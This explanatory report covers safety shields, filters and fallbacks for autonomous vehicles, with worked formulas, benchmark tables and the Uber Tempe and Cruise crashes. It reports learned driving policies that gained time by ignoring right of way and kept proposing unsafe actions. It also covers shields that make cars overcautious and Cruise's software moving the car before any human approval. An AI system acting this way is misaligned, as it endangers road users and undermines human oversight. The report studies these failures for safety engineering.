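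The abstract model lists how the surroundings could respond to each action. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include every response that matters to the rule. The program then treats driving as a game against the surroundings and finds all the states from which the car can always avoid the error state, whatever the surroundings do. An action is safe if it always leads to one of these states.

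Suppose a light is red and will stay red for a while. Once a second, the car lowers its speed by 5 m/s, holds it or raises it by 5 m/s, and then travels at the new speed for that second. It needs 5 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 15 metres to stop from 15 m/s. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the program would find:

| Distance to the line | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | safe | safe | safe |
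| 25 m | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 10 m | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 4 m | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

If the car accelerates 25 metres from the line, it will still be 10 metres short of it a second later, so it won't have broken the rule yet. But it will be travelling at 15 m/s and unable to stop in time, so the shield has to block the action while the car still has room to brake.

Developers can put the shield before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy removes the unsafe actions, and the policy chooses from the rest. A shield placed after the policy checks the chosen actions and replaces only the unsafe ones, which works even if the policy has already been trained without a shield. The policy can also rank the actions, in which case the shield executes the first safe one. If the ranking at 10 metres is "hold, accelerate, brake", the car brakes because the first two actions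 are unsafe.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes another correction method, projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. This suits steering and acceleration because they vary continuously.

Listing every state soon becomes impractical. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields that keep a car 20 metres from other vehicles on a simple simulated highway. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the shield has a size of 358 and takes 0.1 seconds to compute. With three lanes and a variable speed, the size grows to 232,216 and the time to 50 seconds. City streets have far more states, so shields for real vehicles usually evaluate a formula or simulate the next few seconds instead of listing every state.

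### Mobileye's following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of such formulas. The best known gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

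d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, w the speed of the front car, ρ the response time and a the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car at B at most. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

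If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

This is a gap of about 2.2 seconds. When the actual gap is smaller than this, the shield overrides the planner and brakes at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Most of the 43 metres comes from the assumption that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front car. If both braked at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough.

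RSS also has rules for sideways gaps, right of way and places with poor visibility. It guarantees that the car will not cause a crash as long as its assumptions hold, though the car could still be in one. This is why "responsibility" is in the name.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far the car is from danger and limits how quickly that margin may shrink. Let h(x) be the margin in state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 when the car is safe. In the standard definition, which Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, also use, every action u must satisfy

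ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all. The filter executes the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the inequality. If the vehicle's equations of motion have a suitable form, finding that action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve in milliseconds.

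For a red light, h can be the distance to the line minus the braking distance: h = d − v²/2b. If b is 4 m/s² and α(h) is 0.5h, the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration, 4(0.5h/v − 1). For a car at 10 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the line | Margin h | Highest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5 m | 30 m | +2 m/s² |
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² |

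The filter slows the car progressively and demands full braking only when the margin reaches zero.

A function h is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, the car is physically able to satisfy the inequality. Developers often skip this check. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, show what can go wrong when h is just the distance to an obstacle and the filter only stops that distance from shrinking by more than a fixed share per step. With a share of 20% and ten steps a second, a car at 50 km/h can keep its speed until it is 7 metres from a stationary vehicle, but it needs 16 metres to stop even when braking at 6 m/s².

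### Simulating a way out

Predictive safety filters avoid this problem by planning further ahead. At each step, the filter searches for a complete plan that starts with the policy's action and ends in a state where the car can stay safe, such as a standstill outside the junction. If no such plan exists, it searches for one that starts with a different action. This search can be slow, so backup-based filters simulate only a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as braking in the lane.

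*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three versions. Model predictive shielding simulates the car following the policy for one short interval and then the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated car stays safe, the real car follows the policy for that interval; otherwise it starts the manoeuvre. Gatekeeper tries many switching times to find the longest period the car can follow the policy and still switch safely. A backup control barrier function uses the smallest margin during the manoeuvre as h and adjusts the policy's action just enough to satisfy the inequality.

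These methods need different information:

| Method | About the car | About other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed shield | A coarse model of what each action does | Every move that matters to the rule |
| RSS gap | Speed, response time, acceleration and braking limits | Speed, gap and hardest braking of the car in front |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and limits on steering and braking | Positions and speeds |
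| Predictive filter | The same, and a safe state to end in | A forecast for the whole plan |
| Backup-based filter | The same, and a backup manoeuvre | A forecast until the manoeuvre ends |

### How shields fail

In the red-light example, a car 4 metres from the line has no safe action left. Xu and colleagues tested how often filters lead cars into such dead ends. They simulated a roundabout with 16 cars and an intersection with 12, both copied from real junctions in Aachen. Every car followed the same learned policy, which they had deliberately stopped training early so that it drove fast and crashed often. The results cover ten such policies in 60 runs of one minute each:

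| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the filter lost its guarantee | Switches to backup braking per 1,000 steps | Cars arriving per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Best filter that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup control barrier function | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

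When cars used a one-step filter, every collision followed a step in which no action satisfied the filter's inequality. Xu and colleagues' own filter permits an action only if all the cars could then brake to a stop along their routes without touching. If this is true at the start, braking is always a safe action that the filter can permit.

The proof doesn't cover a car that starts without a safe option, for example because a van has just pulled out of a driveway five metres ahead. The shield then needs a ranking of violations.

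Another weakness is that both methods rely on assumptions about other drivers. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the car automatically wins if the surroundings do something that the model excludes, so the shield offers no protection from then on. RSS similarly assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake. Suppose the front car in the earlier example hits a broken-down lorry and stops instantly. A rear car that is 43 metres behind and brakes at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The rear car would stop in time only if it braked much harder than the formula assumes.

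Xu and colleagues make even stronger assumptions. Every vehicle in their simulation runs the same filter and broadcasts its position and route without delay. Human drivers do neither, and the simulation includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

A shield also enforces only the rules its developers give it. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of the roundabout with simulated cars. The cars drove 115 km without a collision and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. But their shield has no rule about right of way. The human drivers typically entered ahead of a vehicle already on the roundabout only if it was at least 3.9 seconds away, while the simulated cars did so at 1.4 seconds. In one case, the vehicle on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. About 90% of the time saved came before the merge, so much of the gain probably came from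 ignoring right of way.

For the same reason, a shield that only prevents collisions will let a car run a red light at an empty junction, and one that reuses a training rule will have the same loopholes, like the one in the Tartu rule for red lights.

The shield may also share a perception fault with the planner. Suppose the planner misses one red light in 1,000 and the shield misses one in 100. If they miss lights independently, both miss the same light once in 100,000. If both rely on one camera and low sun blinds it, the shield misses every light the planner misses, so both miss one in 1,000. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of such shared failures in *Towards Safe World Models*, for systems that use the same learned model to choose and evaluate actions.

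Mathematical proofs don't remove this risk. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on a correct map of the safe area, which perception has to supply. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the shield its own sensor, such as radar for obstacles, and by treating hidden areas as occupied. But radar can't read a traffic light, so a shield for red lights needs a second camera or data sent by the traffic light.

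Finally, a backup-based filter can reject a safe action because it judges the policy only through the backup manoeuvre. Kim, Menon and colleagues give the example of a car in a clear lane on a five-lane highway, whose backup manoeuvre is to move to an empty lane further over. There is another vehicle in the lane between. If the car carries on, that vehicle may soon block the manoeuvre, so two of the filters make the car change lanes while it still can, although it could safely have driven straight on. In five simulated trials, the policy stayed in control for this share of the time:

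| Filter | Highway | Hallway with a moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| gatekeeper | 100% | 87.5% |

In the hallway, a robot could avoid the obstacle by moving into a side pocket. With the first two filters, it kept retreating there and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it reached the goal because the filter found that the robot could safely leave the pocket and switch to the backup manoeuvre later. On the highway, however, gatekeeper looked up to six seconds ahead before a three-second manoeuvre, so it relied on a longer traffic forecast.

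### Adding the shield after training

The simplest approach is to train the policy first and add the shield afterwards. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on merging and three other simulated driving tasks. The shield has a safety budget for each drive and spends some of it whenever the car gets too close to another vehicle. An action may use at most

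(remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × traffic factor

where the traffic factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy's action would exceed this limit, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

Across the four tasks, the shield reduced the collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The results for merging depend on how much the traffic changed:

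| Change in traffic | Collisions without the shield | Collisions with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Mild | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| High | 2.5% | 2.0% |

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Oddly, the unshielded policy crashed least when traffic changed most. In the last three rows, the unshielded collision rates (0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254) have the same leading digits as the minimum distances in the paper's appendix (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41), which suggests a copying error. The paper also doesn't report how often the shield intervened or how much it delayed the cars.

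The budget has a weakness too, because careful driving early on lets the car take a larger risk later. If the budget is 1 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.01 per step. After 90 steps without any risk, the limit rises to 0.1 if traffic stays the same. Limits on average cost have the same problem.

### Training with the shield in place

A shield can also protect the car during training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained without a shield in a simple grid world learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. With a shield, it broke the rule only a few times and earned a high reward early on.

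Developers who train this way must decide which action gets the credit. Suppose the policy proposes to run a red light, the shield brakes instead and the car later reaches its goal. If training credits the proposal, the policy learns that proposing to run red lights does no harm. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that developers can either accept this or penalise the unsafe proposal. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

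Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared the two approaches directly, in a robot game instead of traffic. Two four-legged robots on a small field each try to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, and then trained the playing policy with this filter in place. They trained other policies with four standard methods and tested them with and without the same filter. In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends. "Safe" is the percentage of games without a violation:

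| Training method | Filter | Won, symmetric game | Safe | Won, attack and defence | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in place | from the start | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Game ends at a violation | none | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| | added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | none | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| | added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
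| CPO | none | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| | added later | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | none | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| | added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training improved safety in seven of the eight comparisons but lowered the win rate in four, by as much as 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and being interrupted. The policy trained with the filter won far more often. The filter was still imperfect, and at least a tenth of that policy's games included a violation.

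A real robot also played against a human, with ten trials in each role. The robot that had trained with the filter scored in 7 of 10 attacks, and the best of the others scored in 5. The others had no filter in these trials, so the result doesn't show whether it matters if developers add one during training or afterward. The game is also a harsher test than ordinary traffic because the opponent looks for weaknesses.

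Xu and colleagues continued training their crash-prone driving policies with the filter in place, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changed an action, in proportion to the size of the change. The policies had no collisions during this training. When tested afterward without the filter, they had 0.04 collisions per km, down from 0.89. Further training with the original reward and no filter only reduced the rate to 0.59.

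Without the filter, a reward that penalised actions after which the cars could no longer brake safely produced a policy that was about as safe, but the cars collided 0.96 times per km while they learned. The filter's main benefits were therefore safer training and a policy that needs less correction. The filter changed 13.7% of the policy's actions before training and 6.1% after.

### Do shields make cars too cautious?

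A shielded car may brake for dangers that never materialise, hold up traffic or fail to finish its manoeuvre. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a simulated car had to join a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that drive close together. The shield blocked a lane change if the car would be less than two seconds from a collision at current speeds. There were no collisions, but the car abandoned between 6.1% and 8.3% of its attempts. Giving up is less acceptable when the lane is about to end than when the car can try again a minute later.

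RSS can cause a different problem on a motorway. At 30 m/s, with the other values as before, the required gap is 83 metres. Other drivers will move into a gap that large, and each time the car has to brake to restore it. Jin and colleagues add that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe area or get stuck there permanently.

But a shield doesn't always slow traffic down. In Xu and colleagues' test, their filter raised the number of cars arriving per second from 0.87 to 1.20, because fewer cars crashed on the way. Their comparison with human drivers is weaker evidence, since the simulated cars knew each other's routes and ignored right of way. The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk (abrupt change in acceleration) as the human driving.

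How cautious a shield must be depends on the rule. A shield that keeps a safe gap must allow for what another driver might do, so the car loses time whenever that driver does something milder. Enforcing a red light depends mostly on the state of the light, the position of the stop line and the car's braking ability. The red-light shield in the first example permits every action until the car is about to lose its last chance to stop, so it adds no delay beyond what the law requires.

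Developers can make a shield less cautious by changing its assumptions, but this can again put progress ahead of safety. For example, if they assume that the rear car brakes harder, the RSS gap shrinks and traffic flows better. Unlike a lower penalty in a reward, however, this assumption is a specific claim about the car, which engineers can test by braking on a wet road.

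## Falling back to written rules or a human

A shield that rejects an action has to put another one in its place. Often the replacement is just earlier braking, after which the planner carries on. But if the planner keeps proposing unsafe paths, or the car cannot interpret the scene at all, something else has to take over for longer. Developers use four arrangements, often together:

| Fallback | What it does | Usual signal | Who or what decides |
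|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scoring | Picks or corrects one of the learned planner's trajectories | A low score or a predicted collision | A program on the car |
| Parallel planner | Drives with a second, hand-written planner | The main trajectory fails a check or scores lower | A program on the car |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Stops the car in its lane or at the roadside | No trajectory passes, a part fails or the car has hit something | A program on the car |
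| Remote assistance | Asks a person at a distance for advice | The car is unsure | The car decides to ask, and the person answers |

A minimal risk manoeuvre should end in the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a driverless vehicle that cannot continue safely.

### How PDM-Closed drives

A hand-written planner is only worth falling back to if it drives well. The best-known evidence that one can comes from nuPlan, a simulator that replays scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a planner called PDM-Closed on top of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car in front that is more than twenty years old:

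acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the desired gap. The constants a and δ set how strongly the car accelerates. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the target speed is 15 m/s and the desired gap is 20 metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s then accelerates at 0.55 m/s² if the gap is 40 metres, and brakes at 3.2 m/s² if the gap is 10 metres.

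A single target speed made the car either aggressive or slow, so PDM-Closed tries several:

1. It searches the map for the lanes that lead to the destination and follows their centre line.
2. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 proposals by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and in three positions: on the centre line and a metre to either side.
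4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, including how accurately the car's controller would follow it.
5. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

Dauner and colleagues tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios lasting 15 seconds each. PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and 92 when they reacted to the car. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72, less than plain IDM. An extended version of PDM-Closed also won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

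The test suited PDM-Closed in several ways. The simulator gave every planner a detailed map and the true positions of all objects. PDM-Closed also chose its proposals with a score that closely resembled the benchmark's own. That resemblance probably explains only a little of the result, because Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, reached 90 on both versions of Val14 with a textbook planner that uses a different score. (Look did adjust its settings on 84 nuPlan training scenarios, using the official score.)

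### Learned planners since 2023

Learned planners have since closed most of the gap. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, collected most of the recent results below. The CaRL scores come from Look:

| Planner | Type | Val14, others replay recordings | Val14, others react | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
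| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow | learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | rules and learned | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Gigaflow, which was trained without nuPlan's recordings, now beats PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. Systems that combine rules with learning score highest on Val14.

The last column covers 80 rarer situations introduced by *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and its proposals reach only a metre to either side, so in Le Large and colleagues' tests it scored 74 when it could edge past a parked vehicle, 9 when it had to overtake one, and 0 when crashed cars blocked the road. The benchmark heavily penalises a car that makes no progress, as well as one that crashes, so a zero doesn't necessarily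 mean a crash. Waiting behind crashed cars may be the right behaviour for a fallback.

Hand-written planners have improved too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that can change its route as it drives and outperforms PDM-Closed.

The ranking also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. In the reactive version of nuPlan, the other vehicles follow IDM and keep to the centre of their lanes. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces IDM with a learned model of human traffic. On a set of hard scenarios, this change lowered PDM-Closed's score from 75 to 67 and raised Diffusion Planner's from 69 to 76. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed slightly ahead, by 91 to 88. The new traffic is probably the better test, because the recorded paths of human drivers scored 94 in it on the random scenarios, but only 76 among IDM vehicles.

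Another bias works against hand-written planners. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), some of nuPlan's sub-scores measure how closely a planner matches the recorded human driver, so they penalise planners that drive well but differently.

A bigger limitation for preventing rule violations is that the nuPlan score has no term for traffic lights. It covers at-fault collisions, leaving the road, wrong-way driving, progress, time to collision, the speed limit and comfort. A high score therefore doesn't show that a planner would be a good fallback when the main one would run a red light.

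### Two planners and one check

Mosaic runs two planners in parallel: PDM-Closed and the learned planner FlowDrive\*, a version of FlowDrive with some rule-based processing. At each step, both propose a trajectory, and a shared check rejects any that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring program then picks the better of the remaining trajectories, choosing FlowDrive\*'s if they tie. If neither passes the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². This emergency stop doesn't have to pass the check because there is no further fallback.

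Le Large and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, using Val14 with reactive traffic:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive\* with its original check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive\* with the shared check | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
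| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

The check prevented most of the collisions, and adding a second planner prevented no more. But with two proposals to choose from, the car got stuck or failed less often. Its score did fall by up to 2.4 points in four of the 14 scenario types, where it sometimes switched to the weaker planner.

The original checks did less because they only worked below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and braked at about 4 m/s². A check has to detect trouble early enough for the car's braking to stop it in time. A car that starts braking at a rate b when it is T seconds from a stationary obstacle can stop in time only if its speed is at most 2bT. With a two-second warning, that limit is 16 m/s (58 km/h) when braking at 4 m/s² and 32 m/s (115 km/h) at 8 m/s², if the road is dry enough for braking that hard.

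Mosaic also provides a rare measurement of how independent two planners are. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive\* in 0.37%. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail together in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. They failed together in 197, about 70 times as many. A car that pulls out suddenly is difficult for any planner, and both proposals faced the same check with the same simple traffic forecast. Le Large and colleagues concluded that, of the 16 remaining collisions, no planner could have avoided ten and the other driver caused two. The last four came from perception noise and the limits of the shared forecast.

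In nuPlan, both planners receive nearly perfect information, whereas Look tested hand-written planners with the errors of a real perception system. Look kept the perception of UniAD, a learned model that goes from camera images to a trajectory, and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook ones in turn. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator with 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. In the 80 scenarios where a stationary car was in the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the best textbook planner hit it in 13.

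UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner, using the same perception, completed the route in 31 of them, so UniAD's perception was good enough to drive safely in those runs. In the other 151, the textbook planner either crashed too or didn't finish. It did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered at it. In one case, UniAD's planner accelerated away, while the slower textbook planner was hit.

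All sixteen planners had fewer collisions per unit of driving time than UniAD's planner, but only two got further along the route. They also receive no information about traffic lights and have no rule for school buses. As fallbacks, they could prevent some crashes but still pass a stopped school bus.

### What the companies disclose

Waymo describes the layer that checks its planner's trajectories as independent and "AI-based", so it is not simply a list of written rules. The company's head of onboard software told Axios that Waymo has such a check because even the largest AI models "still hallucinate".

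It is unclear how independent the layer is. In Waymo's 2025 description, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss a red light that the decoder misses. Neither description specifies whether the layer has any perception of its own, how often it rejects a trajectory, or whether the car then tries another trajectory, brakes or pulls over.

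The chipmaker NVIDIA sells driving software with two complete stacks: a "safety-certified" stack for perception and planning, and an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in images and language and outputs driving actions. NVIDIA's separate overview, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo. Because the certified stack has its own perception, it could detect a light or a pedestrian that the end-to-end stack misses, which Look's planners could not do. These descriptions don't make clear which stack can override the other or what makes the car switch between them.

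Mobileye has published more about the decision itself. Its method, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, uses three subsystems. The car follows the primary subsystem's decision unless the guardian finds it invalid, in which case it follows the fallback's. The car then goes wrong only if at least two of the subsystems fail. If the car instead braked whenever any of the three detected a need to, it would brake needlessly about three times as often as with one subsystem, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. A majority vote may not produce a decision either, because the three subsystems may each generate a different path.

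If each subsystem is wrong in a share p of situations, and their errors are unrelated, the car is wrong in a share

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in 1,000, that is about three in a million. If any one subsystem could trigger the brakes, the car would brake needlessly three times in 1,000. But if the subsystems' errors coincided as often as those of the two planners in Mosaic, the car would go wrong dozens of times more often. The company tries to keep errors from coinciding by using separate sensing systems that run in parallel and check one another, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

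### Tempe, 2018: braking too late

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
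| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Ended the hold, began to slow gently and sounded an alarm |
| 0 | 39 | Hit her |

The first failure was in prediction. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. By a rough calculation from these speeds, the car was 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres.

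The fallback then made things worse. The hold, which Uber called "action suppression", began whenever avoiding a collision needed harsh braking, and gave the system a second to verify the danger or the human operator to take over. Uber had introduced it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the hold began, and she had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. When the hold ended, the system calculated that braking could no longer prevent the collision. Its design did not allow full braking just to make a collision less severe, so it slowed the car only gently.

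When the hold began, the car was about 22 metres from her. Immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph and given her another 0.4 seconds to get clear. But the system limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the hold alone would not have been enough.

The Volvo had a factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but by design it was off while Uber's system was driving.

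Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, though. Suppose H is the harm from hitting someone and F the harm from a needless emergency stop. Braking does less harm on average when the probability of a real danger is above

F / (F + H)

If a needless stop is a hundredth as harmful as a collision, the car should make an emergency stop when the chance of a collision exceeds about 1%. Near that threshold, 99 out of 100 stops would be false alarms. Passengers would complain, drivers behind might hit the car, and developers would be tempted to raise the threshold. Raising it would put progress ahead of safety in the fallback, as the progress objective can in the reward.

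A car at 43 mph covers 19 metres a second, so waiting for certainty is a poor way to reduce false alarms. The car could brake moderately while it checks. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second takes 7 mph off the speed and does little harm if the alarm is false. After the crash, Uber began keeping an object's movement history when its classification changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

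### San Francisco, 2023: moving when the car should have stayed put

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose whether to pull over or stay where it was based on who was involved, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the impact seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and so chose to pull over. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent found two more errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car had failed to detect where the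 woman was and had located itself incorrectly.

Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where a car may get hit from behind or block an ambulance. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to minimise "safety risks and other disruption", so it was meant partly to keep the car out of other people's way. Waymo's school bus recall involved the same aim, and in both cases the software moved a stopped car that should have stayed where it was.

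The formula for emergency braking also applies here, with F as the harm from blocking the lane and H as the harm from dragging someone. If dragging is a thousand times worse, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above about 0.1%. It is hard to be that sure nobody is there just after hitting a pedestrian, particularly if the pedestrian has disappeared from view. Cruise's software had to judge several things about the collision correctly before it could choose well. A simpler rule is to stay put after any possible contact with a person until somebody has looked, which only requires the software to recognise that contact may have happened.

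Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the time, its cars had driven just over five million miles, so driving on public roads would probably not have revealed the problem before the crash.

A human fallback didn't help in time either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state's utilities commission. The report cites notes from Cruise's interviews with its remote assistance staff, one of whom saw the pedestrian land on the car's bonnet. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The software had started the manoeuvre without waiting for human approval.

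Developers could require the car to get a human's approval before it moves again after a collision. Waiting does little harm on a quiet street, but on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane it may be the most dangerous option. Whether the car stays or moves must therefore depend on where it is as well as on the collision, and developers can mark the worst places to stop on the map in advance.

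Asking a person also helps only if they can see what matters and the question is clear. In Austin, a safely stopped car drove past a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A safer arrangement would keep the car stopped unless the assistant says the way is clear and the car's own sensors confirm it.

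## Testing for violations in rare traffic situations

A situation too rare for road tests to reveal a fault like Cruise's will also seldom appear in a learned planner's training data.

### Why training misses rare situations

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes many safety-critical interactions as "vanishingly rare" in recordings of human driving, and argues that collecting more recordings won't by itself fix policies that fail outside normal traffic. For *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) trained a planner on 744,832 short stretches of driving from nuPlan. These cover 62 types of scenario, an average of about 12,000 stretches per type, but a few common types dominate and the rare ones have far fewer. Only 12,108 stretches show the car recovering from a bad position, and the researchers had to construct those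 by shifting the car and steering it back to its recorded path.

With so few examples, even a handful of recorded drivers who break a rule can strongly influence what the policy learns.

Reinforcement learning can improve on the drivers it learns from, but it has trouble of its own when it uses only recordings, which is called offline reinforcement learning. A network called the critic estimates the return of each trajectory, and the policy learns to choose trajectories with high estimates. The critic trains towards the target

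y = R + γᴴ Q(s′, τ′)

R is the reward collected over a recorded stretch of H steps, s′ is the state at the end of that stretch, τ′ is the trajectory that the policy would choose next, and Q is the critic's own estimate of the value of τ′. If no recorded driver did anything like τ′, no data corrects that estimate.

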